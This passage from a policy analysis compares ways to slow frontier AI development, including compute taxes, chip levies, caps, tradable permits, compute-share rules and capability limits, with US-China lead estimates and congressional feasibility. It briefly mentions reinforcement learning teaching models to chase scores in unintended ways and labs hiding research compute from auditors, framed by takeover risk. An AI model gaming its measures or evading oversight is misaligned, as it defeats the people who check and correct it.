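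The rule is too new to show how well officials can enforce it. The loophole had been open since 2023, and existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule's legal basis is also in doubt, because the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing power was outside its export rules and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it this authority. A tax would need an act of Congress anyway, and that act could settle the legal question.

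American labs should be easier to track abroad than Chinese ones. They sign contracts, file accounts and answer to American courts, and a tax could apply to all their compute, wherever they used it. In the earlier example, labs moved 60 of their 100 units of compute to Canada and gave up 5. If the tax applied abroad, the labs would owe the same on those 60 units as if they had kept them at home. A lab could still move its headquarters, and Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. But a lab that left would remain subject to American licences for its chips.

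On 20 November, President Trump said that companies could build data centres in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", Gulf News reports. Combined with a tax on computing at home, this would remove much of the reason to move abroad. The tax would not slow AI on its own, because Trump's aim is to keep computing power away from China and he wants more data centres in the United States. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. As he described it, the tax falls on companies that build data centres, so an American lab could avoid it by renting from a Canadian company, unless the tax also covered rented computing.

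### Would China win?

Even a tax with no leakage among American labs would leave Chinese labs free to continue at full speed. Trump put the fear briefly: "Whoever wins SI, wins." (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer of 2026 that American companies were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that the United States could use that time, because much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese labs train their models on American models' answers, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, Chinese labs would have less to copy, so the group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up.

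Other estimates of the lead vary. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. It put the average gap between the best private models and the best downloadable ones, most of which are Chinese, at four months in early 2026. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills and found that two Chinese models matched American ones released four and five months earlier. Both gaps were narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for downloadable models in 2025.

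Stanford University's 2026 AI Index claims that the gap between American and Chinese AI has "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). It cites the best American model's lead of only 2.7 per cent in March, but a small difference in score can still take months to make up. More recent figures suggest that the gap is still large. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one index in late November, against 47 for the best Chinese model, and that the gap could grow to nine months. These comparisons all use released models, and labs on both sides may have better unreleased ones.

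The claim about catching up in a year is harder to check than the lead itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a lone American pause might gain only about six months. The two estimates are compatible if Chinese labs progress half as fast without an American frontier to follow. Recent events give this some support. Sources told Reuters that better defences against distillation had delayed the next flagship model of the Chinese lab Z.ai and slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot has attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to its own design changes, and it switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models when American labs made copying harder.

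A tax would slow American labs without stopping them, so it would use up their lead more gradually than a halt would. Suppose the lead is six months, and Chinese labs lose half a month for every month American labs lose. Doubling the price of compute would delay American labs by 3.3 months if algorithms keep improving at their usual rate, and by 6 months if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. The lead would shrink to between 3 and 4.3 months. A tenfold price would delay American labs by 11 to 20 months, and the lead would almost or completely disappear. If Chinese labs didn't slow at all, even a doubled price could use up the whole lead. These figures depend on the guess that Chinese labs would lose half as much time as American labs, but they suggest that the United States could double the price alone without losing its lead and probably couldn't raise it tenfold.

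The AI Futures Project also argues that the United States could speed up again if China got too close. The overhang makes the end of a slowdown dangerous, but in this case it would help American labs catch up quickly. The group suggests that a limit on the risk labs may take should tighten if China regulates too and loosen if China accelerates. A tax rate could follow the same principle.

Its other reply is that racing may not keep the lead either. American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American lab built it. A slower pace would give labs time to improve their security. This is persuasive only if labs use the time that way, and a tax doesn't require them to.

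### What a shared levy would need

A levy at the factory would need only the few countries where companies make the chips, the memory and the tools. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 shows what such a group might look like. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips, exempted 18 allies and partners, and set caps for many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The 18 included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so partners might doubt that a levy set by one president would survive the next.

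Countries outside the group could try to attract labs by tolerating evasion. Under the new rule on rented chips, these countries risk import restrictions and blacklisting. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This suggests that pressure can work on a country that depends on American chips, but it would have much less effect on China.

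Deciding who keeps the money is likely to be the hardest part of the negotiation. Suppose the levy raises $250 billion a year and American buyers pay 70 per cent of it. If the countries with the factories keep the money, most of it goes to Taiwan. If each country gets what its own buyers paid, the United States receives $175 billion. The second arrangement would be easier for Washington to accept, but any government could hand the money back to its own labs as subsidies for compute, which would cancel the slowdown. Members would have to agree not to do this and let each other check. They could also put a share into a common fund. Four per cent would provide $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the 10,000 safety researchers imagined earlier.

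Countries without frontier labs would probably prefer Irwin and colleagues' token tax, which sends revenue to the places where people use AI. Irwin and colleagues doubt that small countries could introduce one alone. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs because many of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition with a large market, such as the EU, would be harder to intimidate. Such a coalition might be able to tax sales to Europeans, but a levy on the chips themselves could hardly succeed if the United States opposed it.

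### Compute in treaty proposals

Treaty proposals to slow AI mostly use inspections and compute limits instead of taxes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they could make the compute limits useless.

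No realistic tax would have the same effect as the ban. A 100 per cent tax would add only about $2.2 million to the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to deter any large company. The ban's threshold is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and accept that the United States would give up its lead.

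They expect an agreement between the United States and China alone to last perhaps a couple of years before the next country catches up. They think the two could persuade nearly every other country to join by offering access to AI for permitted uses and threatening sanctions. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

A shared levy could be an easier place to start than an agreement to stop development, because it needs some of the same monitoring but doesn't require anyone to stop. Factories would have to report every chip, and governments would have to compare records. Those records would later help inspectors find what the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute", chips outside the reach of an agreement. But if China stayed out, its own chips would be dark compute from the start, and the levy wouldn't help find them.

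## Would a cap or an allocation rule work better than a tax?

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit compute directly, as would several plans for slowing AI inside the United States. If a government knew exactly how labs would respond, it could get the same slowdown from either a tax or a limit. But it has to guess, and a wrong guess has different consequences under a tax than under a limit.

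### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes and caps when a government doesn't know what an activity is worth to the companies doing it. A tax fixes the cost of one more unit but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

Suppose a lab's first hour of research compute in a year is worth $10 more than it costs, and the value of the next hour falls by $1 with every billion hours used. Left alone, the lab would stop at 10 billion hours. The government is unsure of the $10 and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be $8 or $12.

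If every hour does $4 of harm to other people, a $4 tax leads to the right amount of research in both cases. The lab stops when the next hour is worth $4, so it does only the research that is worth the harm. That is 4 billion hours in the low case and 8 billion in the high case. A cap has to be the same whichever case holds, and a cap of 6 billion hours allows too much research in the low case and too little in the high case. Either mistake costs $2 billion.

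Now suppose that research does no harm up to 6 billion hours a year and causes a disaster beyond that. A $4 tax would lead to disaster half the time. A $6 tax would prevent it, but in the low case the lab would stop at 2 billion hours and give up harmless research worth $16 billion. A cap of 6 billion hours would prevent the disaster and still allow that research.

When value and harm both change at a steady rate, Weitzman's result is

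advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (b − s) ÷ (2 × b²)

where b is how fast the value of the next hour falls as the lab uses more, s is how fast the harm of the next hour rises, and σ is the size of the government's uncertainty about the lab's value. With constant harm, b is 1, s is 0 and σ is 2, so the tax is better by $2 billion. If the harm of the next hour rose by $3 with every billion hours, the cap would be better by $4 billion.

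The blogger felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI. The post argues for a tax on the grounds that job losses and other social strains should grow gradually as AI improves, but sees a case for a cap in the risk of loss of control or catastrophic misuse, which either happens or doesn't.

But nobody knows where the threshold for a catastrophe is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 10 billion hours, and crossing it does $32 billion of harm. Each extra billion hours in that range then adds a one-in-eight chance of that loss, or $4 of expected harm an hour, which is the case where the tax did better. A threshold favours a cap only if the government has some idea where it is, for example because tests of new models show dangerous abilities emerging.

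A tax also requires a good estimate of how labs respond to prices. Halving a lab's compute would take a price 1.4 times the old one if the elasticity of demand is 2, and 10 times the old one if it is 0.3. A government that assumed an elasticity of 1 and doubled the price would cause a delay of between one month and nearly seven, depending on the true elasticity. A cap at half of what the lab would otherwise have used would cause a delay of 3.3 months at any of these elasticities. The delays under both the tax and the cap still depend on how fast algorithms improve.

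Labs' growth makes the difference larger. A cap can limit a lab to doubling its research compute each year when it would otherwise quadruple it. A tax can do the same only if it keeps rising. By the third year, the tax on an hour of compute that costs $2 would be $14 if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and $126 if it is 0.5. felipecalerof suggests caps that rise at a rate the government can adjust.

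A common argument for taxing carbon rather than capping it is weak for compute. Economists who prefer carbon taxes often point out that one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so setting the tax too low for a year does little damage. But if a lab's compute quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of all the compute it has ever used.

### A cap with a tax beneath it

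felipecalerof would use both instruments. Each company would have a yearly cap on its research compute. Below the cap, a progressive tax would start at a threshold high enough to spare small companies and would climb as a company approached the cap. A separate limit would apply to the size of any single training run.

The government would measure research compute in FLOP, because companies can manipulate spending and chip-hours more easily. The total would cover failed experiments and any computation the company controls whose output helps its research, including its use of other companies' models.

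The three-layer design does well when the government is badly wrong about a lab. In the table, the flat tax is $4 an hour. The progressive tax exempts the first 2 billion hours and then rises by $1 an hour with each further billion, so it also reaches $4 at 6 billion hours. The cap is 8 billion hours.

| Value of the lab's first hour, above cost | Flat tax | Cap at 6 billion hours | Progressive tax with a cap at 8 billion hours |
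|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 4 billion hours | 6 billion | 5 billion |
| $12 | 8 billion | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| $16 | 12 billion | 6 billion | 8 billion |

The last row shows a lab that values research more than the government thought possible. Under the flat tax, it uses twice as much compute as the government intended. The progressive tax alone would have limited it to 9 billion hours, and the cap limits it to 8 billion. The flat tax raises much more, from $16 billion in the top row to $48 billion in the bottom one, compared with $4.5 billion to $18 billion for the progressive tax.

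Without the limit on single training runs, a lab could put its whole year's allowance into one enormous run and jump ahead, because slower research takes a long time to result in weaker models. The limit would also be harder to evade than the allowance, because a huge run is harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments are. But the limit would have to be low to matter. felipecalerof's example of 10²⁷ FLOP is more than ten times what Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

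Caps on individual companies may slow the field less than they slow each company. Labs learn from one another's published work and leaked ideas, so five capped labs may together advance faster than any one lab's size suggests. felipecalerof concedes that this might call for a cap on the whole field.

### Permits that labs can trade

A cap on the whole field could take the form of tradable permits. The government would issue permits for a fixed number of research hours, and a lab would need one for every hour it used. The total number of hours would be certain. Labs could buy and sell permits, and the market price would work like a tax on each hour.

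Suppose the government gives each of the three labs in the table 6 billion permits, for a total of 18 billion. At a price of $6 a permit, the lab that values compute least keeps 2 billion, the middle lab keeps 6 billion, and the lab that values it most ends up with 10 billion. Total research is the same as under three equal caps, but the compute is worth $16 billion more because it goes to the labs that value it most. If the government auctioned the permits instead of giving them away, it would collect $108 billion.

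felipecalerof thinks permits suit AI poorly, because compute, unlike carbon, does different amounts of harm in different hands. The example suggests a further problem. Permits flow to whoever will pay most, and that is probably the lab closest to dangerous capabilities. felipecalerof makes the same point about taxes in a footnote. Leaving compute with its highest bidder is efficient for most goods, but not if the highest bidder also creates the most risk. A rich lab could also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals. The government could forbid anyone to hold more than a set share, which would bring back the cap on each company.

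### Minimum shares for customers and safety

An allocation rule restricts how a lab divides its compute without limiting the total. The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 proposal would require frontier labs to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. In an emergency, the government could raise the customers' share to 100 per cent, which would amount to a pause. The group says the proposal could take effect almost immediately, but warns that labs might generate training data in advance and that researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

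Dean and Larsen's simpler November plan caps capabilities research at about 15 per cent of compute. They illustrate a similar shift with the lab whose compute disclosure served as the example tax return. Capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of the lab's compute to 19 per cent, customers' share rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and non-capabilities research, which includes safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

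Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. In the example used earlier for the delay formula, 66 per cent of the lab's compute counts as capabilities compute, so the cap would cut it 4.4-fold. If compute quadruples every year and algorithms triple in efficiency whatever the lab does, the formula gives a delay of about seven months. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the delay is about 13 months. A year is therefore plausible but near the top of the range, and the delay would be shorter if the labs already used a smaller share of their compute for capabilities. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something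 more lasting, such as an international agreement.

The tax rate needed to match that cut is very uncertain. The price of research compute would have to rise to 2.1 times its pre-tax level if the price elasticity of demand is 2, 4.4 times if it is 1, and about 140 times if it is 0.3.

A fixed share has the same weakness as a constant tax. It cuts capabilities research once, and then that research grows as fast as the lab does. It would also push labs to build more data centres, because under a 15 per cent cap a lab must buy nearly seven chips to use one more for capabilities. A lab that belongs to a cloud company might try to count the company's ordinary business in its total, so the law would have to define which compute belongs to the lab.

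The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when time is worth less. One of its two alternatives would let labs use a model to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI assistance turned out not to matter much, and a large effect if it sped research up dramatically, so sceptics of an intelligence explosion might accept it.

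The other would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each lab creates, and a law might allow each lab no more than a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is loose, since three labs each running that risk for 18 months would together have a 42 per cent chance of causing one. Aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit would reward labs for using safer methods as well as for going slower, and the AI Futures Project considers it the best option if somebody competent runs it.

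The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the government to prepare for this kind of shift without ordering it yet. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications, safety research or society's defences against misuse. IFP's 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP doesn't specify the incentives or settle whether the government should influence how labs use the freed compute. A tax on the riskiest research would be one possible incentive, but a levy on all chips wouldn't fit the plan, because IFP wants any measure to target only dangerous development and avoid slowing the spread of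 existing AI.

### What the lab leaders want

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would rather limit models' capabilities than the compute that goes into them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law for frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (in Spanish), labs would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

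Amodei thinks compute caps are worse than blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. He would have an agency such as CAISI set the thresholds and proposes no specific values for them.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He allows for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks of delay, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal version, would add at most 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter because a lab could keep working with its older models while it waited. Even so, the legal version might cause more delay than doubling the price of compute.

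Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is 1 and algorithms triple in efficiency each year, a permanent rise of about a third in the price of compute would cause a similar delay.

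The blogger thezvi agrees with much of Amodei's outline but doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain an unwilling lab. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that a company could fairly easily satisfy the letter of such a law. A company would owe a tax whatever its intentions, but paying it wouldn't show that the company was operating safely.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would loosen as confidence in safety grew. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 4 means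 the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text.

A limit on perplexity has one advantage over compute caps and compute taxes. A better algorithm lets a lab do more with the compute it is allowed or can afford, but it also brings the lab to a perplexity limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better target than compute for this reason. The same post notes that perplexity scores depend on how a model splits up text and on its training data, which makes labs hard to compare.

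In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) argues against using perplexity as the limit. He considers it an excellent research tool but notes that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. ITHome reports his example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on an index of capabilities against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects labs to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores in unintended ways. He would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, outside auditors and a waiting period before internal use.

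Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would fail to prevent. Among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent range 35 to 75). A limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this result applies to the leading labs, especially if they could improve models only through later training. If it does apply, a limit that halved the speed of progress would still slow development more than a constant tax.

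### Users, checks and political favours

| Instrument | Certainty of slowing | Effect on ordinary users | What auditors need | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip levy | Low, especially while chips are scarce | Higher prices for all | Sales records | High |
| Tax on research compute | Fairly low | Probably more compute for customers | Lab logs | Medium |
| Cap on research compute | High | Probably more compute for customers | Lab logs | None |
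| Auctioned permits | High in total, low for each lab | Probably more compute for customers | Lab logs and permit records | Medium to high |
| Minimum shares | High at first, then fades | More compute for customers | Lab logs and published research | None |
| Capability limits | Depends on the tests | New models arrive later | Access to unreleased models | None |

felipecalerof suggests that caps may be easier to enforce than taxes because they apply to physical quantities. That is true of chips but mostly false of research compute, since either instrument requires someone to decide which hours were research. The temptation to cheat is also about the same. If a tax and a cap hold a lab to the same amount of research, one more hidden hour is worth the same to it under both. A cap has a small advantage for labs well below it, whose records auditors need not check closely. Errors could matter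 more under a low cap. If a lab could hide capabilities research equal to 6 per cent of all its compute, a 15 per cent cap would really be a 21 per cent cap, and the seven-month delay would shrink to five and a half.

The AI Futures Project argues that compute rules leave a government little room to punish a company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to every lab. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the violation would appear in the logs. Risk assessments are easier to abuse because they rest on the assessor's judgement. Amodei's capability thresholds would have the same problem, as would felipecalerof's proposal to offer a higher cap to labs with a convincing safety case.

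A tax leaves some room for favoritism. A single rate treats everyone alike, but taxes tend to accumulate exemptions, as the January chip tariff did. Permits would probably be worse if the government gave them away, because officials would be deciding who gets assets worth billions of dollars.

### What could pass Congress

The US Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill. Reconciliation, a procedure from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, lets a simple majority pass changes to taxes and spending. Both houses must first agree on a budget resolution that tells their committees how much to raise or spend. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. It takes 60 votes to overrule a valid objection.

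A tax on chips or research compute should meet that test. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which passed through reconciliation, charged oil and gas companies for methane leaks, starting at $900 a tonne and rising to $1,500 within two years. Like a compute tax, the charge was meant to discourage an activity and raise money. Spending the revenue on safety research could also qualify, and so could the auditors, if the law presented them as a way to collect the tax.

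A cap, or a rule that reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers, would probably not qualify, because it raises no money. A cap written as a tax, for example a charge of $1,000 for every research hour above the limit, would raise almost nothing because no lab would pay it. The more closely a tax resembled a cap, the easier the objection would be to make. A moderate version might survive. If the law charged $2 an hour for capabilities compute above 15 per cent of a lab's total, the lab in the example return would owe $1.02 billion a quarter, and it could cut that bill by moving compute to its customers.

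Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which makes a reconciliation bill possible. They could start from Wyden's data-centre tax, though its rate is too low to slow anyone. But the president could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Without that majority, a compute tax would need the signature of Trump, who wants more data centres in the United States, or of a different president from 2029.

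The other plans also face the veto and the 60-vote threshold. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics want to go much further: *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Casar and Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Labs may accept a cap more readily than a tax, since it would restrain their rivals equally and let them keep their money.

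The president might also act without Congress. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require labs to slow down, though it says some measures may need congressional approval. A commenter on its blog doubts that the government has this power, arguing that no existing law mentions compute allocation or training runs, and that the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the main emergency-powers law does not authorise peacetime tariffs.

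The methane charge also shows how easily a simple majority can undo a tax. In 2025 a Republican Congress used reconciliation to postpone the charge until 2034. Postponing a compute tax in the same way would release any overhang it had built up. By contrast, a cap that needed 60 Senate votes to pass would normally need 60 to repeal.

### Using a tax and a cap together

A tax could pass first and make a later cap easier to design. The government would need the same logs and auditors for both, and the tax would pay for them. The labs' response would also show how much they value compute, and uncertainty about that is what makes it difficult to choose between a tax and a cap in Weitzman's analysis. If a tax that raised the price of research compute by 25 per cent cut its use by 20 per cent, the elasticity would be about 1. If it cut use by 6 or 7 per cent, the elasticity would be about 0.3, and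 the government would know that only a cap could slow labs much. The measurement would be rough because the government would have to estimate how much research compute would have grown without the tax.

Once a lab reaches its cap, the tax no longer slows it and only raises money. The tax still slows labs below the cap, and it limits the damage if the government sets the cap too high. Adding a cap would reduce revenue but probably leave enough for safety research. If the five largest labs used half of their roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents for research, a $2 tax that halved that research would raise about $27 billion a year. Adding a 15 per cent cap would reduce this to about $16 billion, still more than the $10 billion budget for 10,000 researchers.

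Introducing the tax before the cap carries a political risk. A treasury used to receiving $27 billion a year would lose $11 billion of it when the cap took effect, and might argue for a higher cap. Passing both in one law would avoid this, but the cap would then need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could instead start the tax at a low rate. The remedies discussed earlier, fixing the research budget and returning the surplus to the public, would also help.
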